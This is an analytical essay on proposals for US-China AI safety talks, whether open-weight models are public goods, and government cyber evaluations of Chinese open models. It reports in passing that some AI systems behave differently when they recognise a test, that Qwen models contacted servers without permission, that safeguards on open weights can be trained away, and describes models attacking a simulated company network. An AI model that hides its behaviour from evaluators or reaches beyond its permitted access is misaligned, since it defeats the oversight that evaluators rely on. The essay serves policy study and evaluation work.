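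Even a government that wants to win the AI race has reasons to care about its rival's safety. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* repeats a point by the writers Yang and Zhang that a cyberattack big enough to shut down much of China's manufacturing would have global effects like those of the COVID pandemic.

### Four proposals

MacCarthy and Schonander make the most modest proposal. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and explain how they test models for certain dangers and what they do about any they find. These dangers are cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and failures such as defective code that could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. Neither side would owe the other anything for what it learned. They particularly oppose trades, such as letting China buy more powerful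 chips if it restricts its open models.

Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, propose that the two countries first agree on a set of severe dangers that clearly threaten both, then work out good ways to test for them and build safeguards. For example, experts could discuss how to safely study in a laboratory whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds faster than published papers do. Knight and Singer compare this to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete but follow common safety standards. The comparison leaves out regulators, who can ground an unsafe aircraft from either company, whereas no regulator has that power over AI models in both countries.

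Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper focus more narrowly on open-weight models. In The Wire China after the Beijing summit, they suggest a working group that would meet regularly and take advice from leading developers. If it went well, the group could write common standards for high-risk open models. Later it might discuss red lines, or limits on risk or capability that neither country should cross, for both open and closed models.

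The consultant Triolo would introduce red lines much earlier. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his proposal for a "crisis management mechanism" in which the two governments would define the red lines. In Johns Hopkins SAIS's *ACF Voices on the Trump-Xi Beijing Summit* (2026), he also calls for much closer collaboration on guardrails for releasing models that could escape control or help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

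| Proposal | Topics | Participants | Form | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; failures in critical infrastructure | Technical experts from government agencies, backed by senior officials | Regular exchange of best practice, without negotiation | Discuss how to secure them, but don't press China to restrict them |
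| Knight and Singer | Severe dangers common to both countries; testing; safeguards | Researchers outside government but close to it; Britain and others could help | Shared understanding of the risks, then common best practice | A source of risk, with no separate plan |
| Loke and Casper | Risks of open-weight models | Policy and technical experts, with advice from developers | Regular working group, perhaps leading to standards and red lines | The starting point |
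| Triolo | Cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft, use by third parties | Experts in cyber, AI and intelligence, including people from the laboratories | Crisis mechanism with red lines | Not singled out, but he wants guardrails on releasing dangerous models |

MacCarthy and Schonander think it is too early for red lines, which should wait until smaller exchanges have restored some trust. But the planned incident channel already needs some threshold for its use. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, in an interview with VOA, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. For accidents, the governments need only agree on when to call each other. A red line on deliberate attacks would require each government to give up something it might want to do, so it makes sense to start with accidents.

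The choice of participants involves a trade-off between expertise and authority. Knight and Singer favour researchers at places such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, who understand the technology and have access to officials. Xiao Qian calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap": companies and universities know the most about frontier AI, but governments make the policy and manage the crises. But outside experts can't replace officials. Kyle Chan said at an October Brookings event, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), that official talks matter because they show that China's leaders have approved the engagement. MacCarthy and Schonander's combination of senior officials and technical experts handles the trade-off best, provided that each government sends both groups.

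### Acting in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment in Washington proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own models because it considers this essential to its own security, regardless of what the other does. Neither would have to make matching promises. MacCarthy and Schonander have adopted the idea as the framework for their exchange.

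Technical cooperation between rivals can work where each country benefits from acting alone. Suppose that testing a model thoroughly costs a country $10 million and prevents $15 million in damage to that country. It gains $5 million by testing even if its rival does nothing, so it has reason to test without an agreement.

Now suppose the same test prevents harm worth only 6 at home and another 6 in the other country. A country that tests alone loses 4. If both test, each gains 2 (6 + 6 − 10), but each would gain 6 by leaving the testing to the other. Parallel action fails here because it relies on each country acting in its own interest.

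Talks can change the second case even if neither country promises anything. If the two countries share methods that cut the cost of the test from 10 to 5, each gains 1 by testing alone. Talks might also persuade officials that the danger at home is greater than they had thought, which would have the same effect.

Sheehan believes each country can learn from the other. Technical research on frontier AI safety is more established in the United States, while China has spent four years building a system for registering and testing models. Experts from Chinese industry, universities and government write the system's technical standards together. He doesn't want Washington to copy Chinese rules on speech. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model, say, 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

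He also insists that the dialogue must not become a negotiation over chips, and that the United States should walk away if that is all Chinese officials want. He argues that a government that adopts safety measures as a grudging concession won't keep working on a problem that constantly changes.

Xiao treats the two subjects as more closely linked. She writes that governments could help the talks by avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session. Washington introduced such measures before the Shenzhen meeting. The presidents met anyway, but Chinese experts may say less in technical talks if they expect their answers to inform the next round of controls.

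### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

Both governments want to keep dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists, and they can work on this without limiting their own armed forces. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by members of an unofficial dialogue that Brookings has run with Tsinghua University since 2019. In the opening essay, Chan proposes three measures.

The first measure Chan proposes is a common set of guidelines on what AI models should refuse to do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Without shared guidelines, someone refused help by American models could try Chinese ones, or the reverse, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". The second is for the two countries to share information about people who try to misuse models, including examples of their prompts and patterns of behaviour. The third is an emergency line. If a criminal group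 attacked an American bank and made the attack appear to come from China, officials could use the line to clarify the source before the United States retaliated.

Open models weaken the first two measures, since a user can train away a model's refusals and the developer has no record of the prompts. They affect the emergency line less, because officials can discuss an attack before they know which model the attackers used.

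Another contributor, Qi Haotian, points to protections outside the model. He writes that AI tools for designing organisms are most dangerous when laboratories have weak oversight and people can move materials across borders. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings suggests screening people who want to use advanced equipment for making DNA. Such checks work whether a person has used an open or a closed model.

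Qi wants the two countries to build trust by starting with small, well-defined projects. He also opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities, because they could hold back poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng, in the last essay, comes closer to supporting restriction and would keep the most dangerous capabilities away from non-state actors, which for an open model could mean not publishing it. But Zheng recognises that nuclear non-proliferation is a poor guide for AI, because it relied on controlling scarce materials and AI can be copied. Zheng also thinks Washington and Beijing would have to bring in other countries through the United Nations.

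O'Hanlon supports Chan's measures but doubts they will be enough while the major powers use advanced technology against each other. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence. If he is right, technical talks can't achieve much without progress on the wider conflict. Chan's emergency line would still be useful, because governments most need to tell a crime from an act of war when they are close to fighting.

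### What Chinese experts propose

Xiao proposes more than an exchange of best practice. She suggests that the governments identify kinds of critical infrastructure to protect and explore "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities using AI, which would resemble Triolo's red lines but be voluntary. For emergency communication, she would start with named contacts in the relevant agencies and develop a more formal arrangement later.

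She also recommends cooperation on protecting children and helping workers whose jobs AI changes, because these subjects are less politically sensitive. Talks on them might create goodwill, but could also take up the agenda without making anyone safer from a dangerous model. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publicly setting out clear aims for the talks by September, which left Americans to propose much of the agenda.

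*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May, summarises other proposals. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, proposes building on the 2024 statement about human control of nuclear weapons. He wants other nuclear powers to join it. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants China and the United States to agree on more detailed limits.

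Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanges on testing methods and incident reports, but only on equal terms. She writes that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules the United States wrote alone. She also warns against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian technologies, including open-source models, as security threats.

### Should open models come first?

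Loke and Casper would start cooperation with open models because they think the two countries' interests are unusually close there. Both governments promote open models at home, and each country is exposed to the other's releases. A disaster involving an open model could also turn the public in both countries against open models in general, much as Chernobyl turned people against nuclear power. They also argue that cooperation would require less trust because researchers anywhere can examine published weights.

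Both countries have begun some of this work. Loke and Casper report that China's internet regulator urged developers of open models in 2025 to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and that a think tank with government ties tested 15 leading Chinese open coding models for misuse and other risks. In the United States, CAISI has also tested open models, including DeepSeek's. A working group could start by comparing these tests.

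MacCarthy and Schonander also want experts to collaborate on securing open models, which they call an unsolved technical problem. They worry that Beijing would treat pressure for fewer open releases as containment, and Cai's warning suggests that they are right. Loke and Casper likewise acknowledge that China values open models partly because they weaken the effect of American chip controls, and that either side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other.

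The two pairs of writers therefore disagree more about where expert discussions should lead than about what they should cover first. A common standard for high-risk open models would have to specify what happens when a model fails it. A ban on publishing models that fail would restrict open release and affect Chinese developers most, because they release nearly all their models openly. American laboratories could still sell similar capabilities through closed services, so a rule worded the same for both countries could favour the United States.

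Parallel action also works poorly for dangerous open models. When a developer holds one back, its own country loses users and perhaps influence, while much of the protection goes to people abroad. Holding back may therefore be worthwhile only if both countries do it, as with the test where half the harm it prevents would have occurred in the other country.

Beijing's own draft controls on exporting model weights, which came out after both proposals, suggest that Chinese officials don't regard every restriction as an American trap. Without making demands, American experts could ask how China's Commerce Ministry chose its thresholds and explain how they themselves judge dangerous capabilities. Pressing the ministry to refuse licences would still look like containment.

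Cooperation would probably be most workable if it started with ways of securing open models and left each government to decide what to restrict. This may produce little at first, since a standard cannot usefully require a safeguard that nobody knows how to build.

### Talks without commitments

Sceptics doubt that talks can change anything if neither side has to act afterwards. The Geneva meeting of 2024 supports them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who attended recalled that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. This suggests that the two sides disagreed about the danger itself, which better-chosen delegates might not have resolved. Chinese leaders now speak about the danger more seriously, but they can do so without committing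 to anything.

Sheehan accepts that American officials can't simply trust Chinese assurances, but argues that a long technical conversation still shows whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and tried to build protections against it. For example, some AI systems may behave differently when they recognise a test. A delegation that can explain in detail how it deals with this has probably done some testing, while one that has only prepared a statement will soon run out of answers. Sheehan treats this as evidence about what the other government might do, but admits it is no guarantee.

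In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials mention a more self-interested benefit of the talks, which can give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can learn about the United States in the same way, which will limit how frank either side is.

Knight and Singer offer a precedent from biology. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, and scientists around the world condemned him. China punished him and later brought its rules on gene editing closer to international standards, though no treaty required it to. But the scandal embarrassed Beijing, so the case is better evidence that outside pressure can work than that quiet talks can. It is also an imperfect guide to AI, because a powerful open model might give China an advantage over the United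 States, and gene-edited babies did not.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw on the regular talks between the US and Chinese militaries about safety at sea. They conclude that such talks can last if they are held on a schedule, keep to a narrow subject and are useful to both sides. The maritime talks have still been fragile. China suspended them in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

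### How far commitments can go

Few specialists expect a large agreement soon. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the October event that arms control was the wrong framework for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it. He thought common standards and guidelines were more realistic. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

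Such judgements can quickly become outdated. In the same article, published days before the Beijing summit, Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center said almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance. Trump and Xi agreed that week to hold a dialogue.

Narrow commitments are possible but slow to negotiate. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* says the 2024 nuclear statement took more than a year to negotiate, even though hardly anyone wants AI to control nuclear weapons. China was suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia, its partner, had opposed similar language elsewhere. That statement required little of either side. A limit on releasing valuable models would presumably take far longer, and the models might have changed completely by then.

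Some Americans would rather not seek binding commitments. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes crisis channels and voluntary norms but warns that finance ministries might negotiate binding frameworks to have something to announce at a summit. The institute, which favours free markets, fears that the United States would restrain itself while China did not. Sheehan shares some of this caution, but he would welcome binding agreements as a bonus.

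The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning institute, is more worried about moving too slowly. It argues that researchers need time to learn how to control advanced AI, and that the two governments can help provide it. Exchanging best practice doesn't directly create that time, because each country's laboratories can still release new models as fast as before. Sheehan concedes that parallel action may not be enough and that the two governments might then have to adapt quickly. With regular technical exchanges, their experts would at least understand each other's tests already when they had to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release.

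## Do open models meet the definition of a public good?

An open model that people have already downloaded is close to a public good, but the chips that run it are private goods, and a developer can keep its next model to itself. A model can also meet the economic definition and still do more harm than good. Anyone who wants the United States and China to treat open AI as a shared resource therefore has to show more than that the files are free to copy.

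### Using a model and keeping others out

Weights are non-rival. If a hospital in Lima downloads DeepSeek V4, a hospital in Jakarta can still download the same files, and both can use them at once. One hospital's work may even help the other, because people often publish the tools and adapted versions they make.

Running the weights, however, takes electricity and chips, and a chip processing records for a hospital in Lima can't process records for one in Jakarta at the same time. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, warn that scarce computing power concentrates influence in a few organisations even when models are open. They add that adapting an existing model instead of training a new one partly makes up for the shortage.

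Some of the benefits also shrink as more people share them. A law firm that is the only one using a good model can undercut its competitors, but it loses this advantage once they download the model too. The firms' clients still gain from cheaper work, so the model remains useful to everyone, but a company or government that mainly wants an edge over others will value it less once they have it too.

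It is hard, but not impossible, to exclude people from using a model after its release, and developers can try to do so through the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires very large platforms to ask for separate permission, and some "responsible AI" licences forbid uses such as surveillance and disinformation. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports one expert's view that copyright may not cover weights at all, which would make such terms hard to enforce worldwide. Licences are therefore more likely to stop large companies than criminals.

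Bans on hosting a model exclude casual users more than determined ones, and export controls on chips leave people with a model file they can't run.

The surest way to exclude people from using a model is to withhold its weights. Alibaba did this with its newest flagship Qwen model, and the Chinese government could refuse licences for future releases under its draft export rules.

| What "open models" might refer to | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can anyone keep people out? | Closest type of good |
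|---|---|---|---|
| Weights already released under a permissive licence | No | Only with difficulty | Public good |
| The computing power to run them | Yes | Yes, through prices or export controls | Private good |
| The next model, before its release | No | Yes, by not publishing it | Club good |

Non-rivalry and non-excludability are matters of degree, as the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom stressed, so "public good" is a fair description of the released weights. It doesn't describe the supply of new models, because the licence for a released model doesn't give anyone a right to later ones.

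### Who benefits, and "digital public goods"

Open models don't meet Kaul and colleagues' strict definition of a global public good, which requires the benefits to reach everyone. Many people lack the computing power, skills or internet connection to use them, and a model may work badly in their language. A Cambodian official told Stinckwich and colleagues that AI without Khmer would be useless there. Cambodians who have the data and chips can add Khmer to an open model without asking the developer. Models under permissive licences probably meet the looser definition, which doesn't require every country to benefit.

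United Nations bodies use a related term, "digital public good", for open software, data, content and AI systems that meet a published standard. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and an Indian think tank started in 2019, maintains the standard and a register of the goods that meet it. The standard's nine requirements include an open licence, respect for privacy laws, a design meant to prevent harm, and relevance to the UN's development goals in areas such as health and poverty. The alliance therefore considers whether something is beneficial, whereas economists can call something a public good even if it harms some people.

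In a United Nations University study for the Asian Development Bank, Stinckwich and colleagues examined how AI fits this standard. They reviewed existing policies and research, interviewed 20 experts and surveyed 37 people from governments, companies, universities and other organisations. The register held 241 verified goods at the start of 2026. In a foreword, the university's rector writes that no AI system had received formal recognition, though the alliance was tentatively reviewing a few.

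Training data is one obstacle. An advisory group convened by the alliance and UNICEF recommended that AI models meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, but hardly any commercial developer's models do. Proof of safety is another obstacle, because much of the harm from AI depends on who uses a model and for what, which its developer can't know at release. Stinckwich and colleagues think a pass-or-fail test of openness suits AI badly, and prefer a graded scale for describing what each developer has released.

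The survey respondents gave their highest rating, 4.70 out of 5, to free access without interference from third parties. They gave their lowest, 4.03, to being free of charge, though respondents in countries less prepared for AI rated it considerably higher. Those who placed more weight on a system being open source tended to place less weight on its public benefit. This pattern is only suggestive, because there were just 37 respondents and the researchers did not choose them at random, but it fits a remark by one of the academics they interviewed: "The public good is not the AI. The public good is the SDGs" (the UN's development goals).

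DeepSeek V4's released weights are about as close to an economist's public good as any software, but V4 would probably fail the alliance's standard because DeepSeek discloses so little about the model's training data.

### Why too few people pay for open models

Suppose, using invented numbers, that training a model costs $100 million and that 1,000 organisations would each gain $0.5 million from it, after paying for the chips to run it. The total gain is $500 million, so the model would leave the world $400 million better off. But no organisation will spend $100 million to gain $0.5 million. If each contributed $0.1 million, they would cover the cost and each gain $0.4 million overall, but, as with the street light, each would do better still by letting the others pay.

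The developer of a closed model avoids this problem because it can charge each organisation $100,000 for access and recover its costs. But if another 1,000 small organisations would gain only $50,000 each from the model, none of them will pay that price. The world then loses $50 million in benefits, even though copying the model for them would cost almost nothing.

Someone may still pay for an open model because of a side benefit, like the neighbour who built the street light partly for status. If a chip maker expects the release to add $120 million to its chip profits, it will pay the $100 million alone. Economists call a group "privileged" when at least one member has the means and the motive to supply the good whatever the others do. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to the great powers.

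However, the chip maker bases its decision on the $120 million, not the $500 million that users gain. A model for diagnosing tropical diseases might be worth as much to the world but sell few chips, so nobody would train it. Open models can therefore be plentiful overall but scarce where the people who need them are poor.

### When a release does more harm than good

Now suppose that releasing the same model adds a 1% chance of a disaster costing $60 billion, another invented figure. The expected harm is 0.01 × $60 billion, or $600 million. Subtracting that and the $100 million training cost from the $500 million in benefits leaves a net value of −$200 million. The world would be better off without the model, even though its weights are still free to copy.

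A small change in the estimated risk can change the result. If the added chance of disaster is 0.5%, the expected cost falls to $300 million and the model is worth a net $100 million to the world. The break-even point is two-thirds of 1%, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely, so people who agree about all the benefits can still disagree about whether to publish.

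The relevant risk is the additional chance of harm from releasing the model. Smith and colleagues point out that people also misuse closed models on a large scale, so they would compare an open release with the closed models and other tools already available. If a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model, withholding this one prevents only the harm that would have happened in the meantime.

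The developer's own calculation may differ. The chip maker in the example earns $120 million and spends $100 million, so it gains $20 million, while nearly all of the $600 million in damage falls on other people. It has a reason to publish unless the law makes it pay for that damage. Developers neither collect most of the benefits nor bear most of the harm, so voluntary release can produce both too few useful models and too many dangerous ones.

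### Best shots

How much cooperation a public good needs depends on how people's contributions combine. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed categories for this in the early 1980s. Varian illustrates them in *System Reliability and Free Riding* with a city's defences. A wall is a total-effort good if its strength depends on the builders' combined work, and a weakest-link good if attackers will climb over wherever it is lowest. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, its defence is a best-shot good.

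Scott Barrett, another economist, applied similar categories to countries. Anomaly's (2009) review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* gives his examples. Any capable country could deflect an asteroid for everybody, but a single country that fails to eliminate polio can prevent its eradication worldwide. Protecting the ozone layer falls in between, because it takes the combined efforts of many countries but not all of them.

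The best open model is a best-shot good. Once one developer publishes it, everyone can use it, and a second model of the same quality adds much less. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 organisations in the earlier example are American and 300 are Chinese. Each country's users gain $150 million, so either government could pay the whole $100 million and leave its country $50 million better off. If the other government pays, its country gains the full $150 million. Each government would prefer the other to pay, but unlike the neighbours with the street light, each would still pay if it were sure the other wouldn't.

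Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* says an asteroid threat is so grave that one country could be relied on to deal with it alone. A somewhat better open model is much less urgent, so countries are more tempted to wait for someone else to build it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people contribute one after another. As the theory predicted, free riding was greatest for best-shot goods and least for weakest-link goods.

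Users don't all need the same model, though. One may want the most capable model, while another wants one that runs on a laptop or handles Khmer well. Cornes (2007) treats best-shot goods as the extreme case of "better-shot" goods, where the largest contribution counts most but smaller ones still add something. "Better-shot" describes open models better than "best-shot" does. Having a second supplier also helps if the first one stops publishing.

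### Weakest links

Protection against misuse is closer to a weakest-link good. Suppose an American open model's safeguards stop 90% of misuse attempts and an equally capable Chinese model's stop 40%. These figures are invented, and the countries could be swapped. A criminal can download either model and will choose the Chinese one, so the world is protected against 40% of attempts, not the average of 65%.

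This gives each country a stake in the other's releases. Raising the Chinese developer's safeguards from 0.4 to 0.5 makes people in both countries safer, while raising the American developer's from 0.9 to 0.95 makes nobody safer. An American official who cared only about Americans would therefore want the Chinese model to be safer, and might protect Americans more by sharing a technique with the Chinese developer than by funding more work at home.

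Varian shows that a total-effort system becomes more reliable as more people take part, while a weakest-link system becomes less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the effort very burdensome. A third model with safeguards of 0.2 would cut the world's protection in half. Users benefit from having many suppliers of capable open models, but each new supplier may have weaker safeguards than the rest.

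Varian also finds that nobody has a reason to make more effort than the least motivated participant. If the Chinese developer is certain to stay at 0.4, the American one doesn't make the world any safer by going beyond 0.4, though it may do so anyway to satisfy its customers or the law. But if both care enough about misuse and each expects the other to reach 0.9, neither gains by falling short. The problem is then more whether they trust each other to reach that level than free riding. Varian notes that a legal standard of care can help by giving everyone an obvious level to aim for. No court could impose one on both countries, but a minimum standard that their experts had worked out together might partly serve the same purpose.

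A shared interest in a public good doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for it. According to *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007), some countries couldn't eliminate smallpox by themselves, so eradication depended on help from others. The campaign struggled to raise money even though the benefits to the world exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1.

The weakest-link model is too simple, partly because it assumes that the two AI models are equally capable. Suppose instead that a criminal could do $100 million of damage per successful attempt with the American model and $10 million with the Chinese one. If the American model blocks nine in ten attempts and the Chinese model blocks four in ten, the average damage per attempt is $10 million with the American model and $6 million with the Chinese one. The better-protected model is then more dangerous, so governments should worry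 most about models that combine high capability with poor safeguards.

The example also treats safeguards as permanent. If someone with moderate skill can train them away, both the 0.9 and the 0.4 drop towards zero for that person, and the developer's main protection is deciding whether to publish. This looks more like what Barrett calls "mutual restraint", a type of good that requires countries to agree on what not to do. Better safeguards on next year's release won't help much while criminals can do the same damage with last year's release.

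Finally, measures outside the model, such as patching software and screening people who want to synthesize DNA, partly protect a country even if the other country's releases are careless. Its stake in those releases is therefore smaller than one would estimate from the numbers alone, though not zero.

### The Venice statement

Some scientists who want global cooperation apply the term "public good" to safety, not to the models. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese experts, took this position in Venice in September 2024. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the Tsinghua governance scholar Xue Lan, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an announcement by the organisation behind the meeting. Tsinghua University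 also used the phrase in the headline of its report, *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024).

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks governments to prepare for AI emergencies, support safety institutes, adopt a framework for assuring that AI is safe, and fund independent research on how to verify safety claims. These measures don't imply that developers should publish their models' weights. Someone who wants to keep the most capable models closed could sign the statement, and so could Shao and Graylin. That makes the statement a broader basis for cooperation than the claim that the models are a public good.

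Safety fits the economic definition fairly well. If two countries prevent an AI-assisted pandemic, they protect everyone else too, and one person's protection takes nothing from another's. Safety research fits less well. Blomquist and colleagues, who include Sheehan and academics from Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, point out that it needs scarce chips, money and specialists, and that laboratories can keep the results secret for a time.

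They also show that AI safety combines all three kinds of effort. Common testing standards need contributions from many countries. Monitoring is a weakest-link problem, since unsafe development anywhere can endanger people everywhere. Finding a way to prove mathematically that a system will behave as intended is a best-shot problem, because one laboratory could do it for everyone. It would therefore be a mistake to handle all of AI safety through one worldwide agreement, or to leave all of it to the leading laboratories.

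Safety research is harder to share than the label "public good" implies. Blomquist and colleagues think governments can separate some of it, including tests, procedures for handling incidents and ways of shutting a system down, from work that makes models more capable. Other safety work, such as making a model more reliable, also improves its performance, and a government may not want to share those improvements with a rival. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that if safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and governments that build the most powerful models will avoid their share of it.

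Anomaly's criticism of Barrett suggests a further limit on what counts as a public good. Anomaly thinks Barrett stretches the concept by applying it to things that a moral theory recommends, and not only to outcomes that almost everyone can recognise as beneficial. Preventing an engineered pandemic is such an outcome, but controlling what a chatbot says about Chinese history is not, although the Chinese standard for generative AI includes it under *anquan*.

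## Do open models make the two countries safer?

Preventing an AI-assisted attack would be a public good, but people can use an open model either to prevent attacks or to carry them out. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on how capable the model is, whether its safeguards still work after someone downloads it, and how long defenders have had to prepare. Most of the public evidence is about cyberattacks, and most of it comes from Western tests of Chinese models.

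### What defenders and attackers gain

A security team can use an open model on its own computers to analyze the records of a break-in without sending them to another company, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, adds that open models let researchers do safety work that requires access to the weights, as some of the institute's own staff do.

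Outsiders can also catch problems that a developer missed or hid. Colville mentions in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Qwen models contacted Alibaba's servers without permission, though follow-up research found that this was probably an accident. People who run a model themselves can watch for such connections and block them. But the weights are only numbers, and examining them doesn't reveal everything a model might do.

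Open models help attackers because users can often remove the safeguards easily, and nobody can stop them or recall the weights. AISI adds that the developer of a closed model can improve its filters whenever somebody gets around them, but permanently loses that option by publishing the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that open weights help researchers and people with fewer resources, but warns that their misuse is harder to prevent and trace.

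Publishing a model too early is a worse mistake than publishing it too late, because a developer can't undo the release of a dangerous model. If it needlessly holds back a harmless one, it can still publish it a month later, and users will have lost only that month.

### How far behind the frontier open models are

The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones limits how long defenders with early access have to prepare. Suppose a hospital needs five months to find and fix the flaws in its systems. With a seven-month lag it finishes in time, but with a four-month lag it is exposed for a month.

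Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's estimate in October 2025 was about three months, according to its *Open-weight models*.

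AISI tested two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, only on cyber skills. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, some suitable for a technically minded beginner and others for a specialist with ten years' experience. It also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

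On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. GLM-5.2 did worse on the network attack, getting about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

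That range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the network attack, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the strongest closed model for cyber work even when it came out. V4-Pro therefore probably lags the best closed models by more than seven months on long attacks.

In the United States, CAISI (2026) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2, comparing its cyber abilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It rated the model's overall ability on a par with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. CAISI later estimated that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was about four months behind leading American systems in cyber abilities, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

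| Tester and date of estimate | Open model | What the tester compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Separate cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate cyber tasks | 5 months |
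| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber capability | About 4 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber capability | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in promoting American AI. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results made it clear that "American AI dominates", according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. CAISI's results are therefore worth checking against a second source. Neither Epoch AI nor Britain's AISI sells models that compete with the ones they test, and AISI's results for GLM-5.2 agree with CAISI's.

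The estimates may not hold for long, since AISI warns that they don't predict whether open models will reproduce the unusually large advances that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

### Have open models caught up with Mythos?

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. If open models are four to seven months behind in cyber capability, one of them should have reached Mythos's level between early August and early November.

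In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the strongest open model for cyber work, but it was behind the strongest American models at writing exploits, or working attacks. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into exploits. The most serious result is an exploit that lets the attacker run any program on the victim's computer. The strongest American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

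Kimi K3 also reached only step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this shows that the model could attack a small, poorly protected company by itself if somebody gave it a way in, though a well-defended bank would be much harder.

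Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company had trained it specifically to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the safeguards. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models as capable as Mythos "have now arrived" in attackers' hands.

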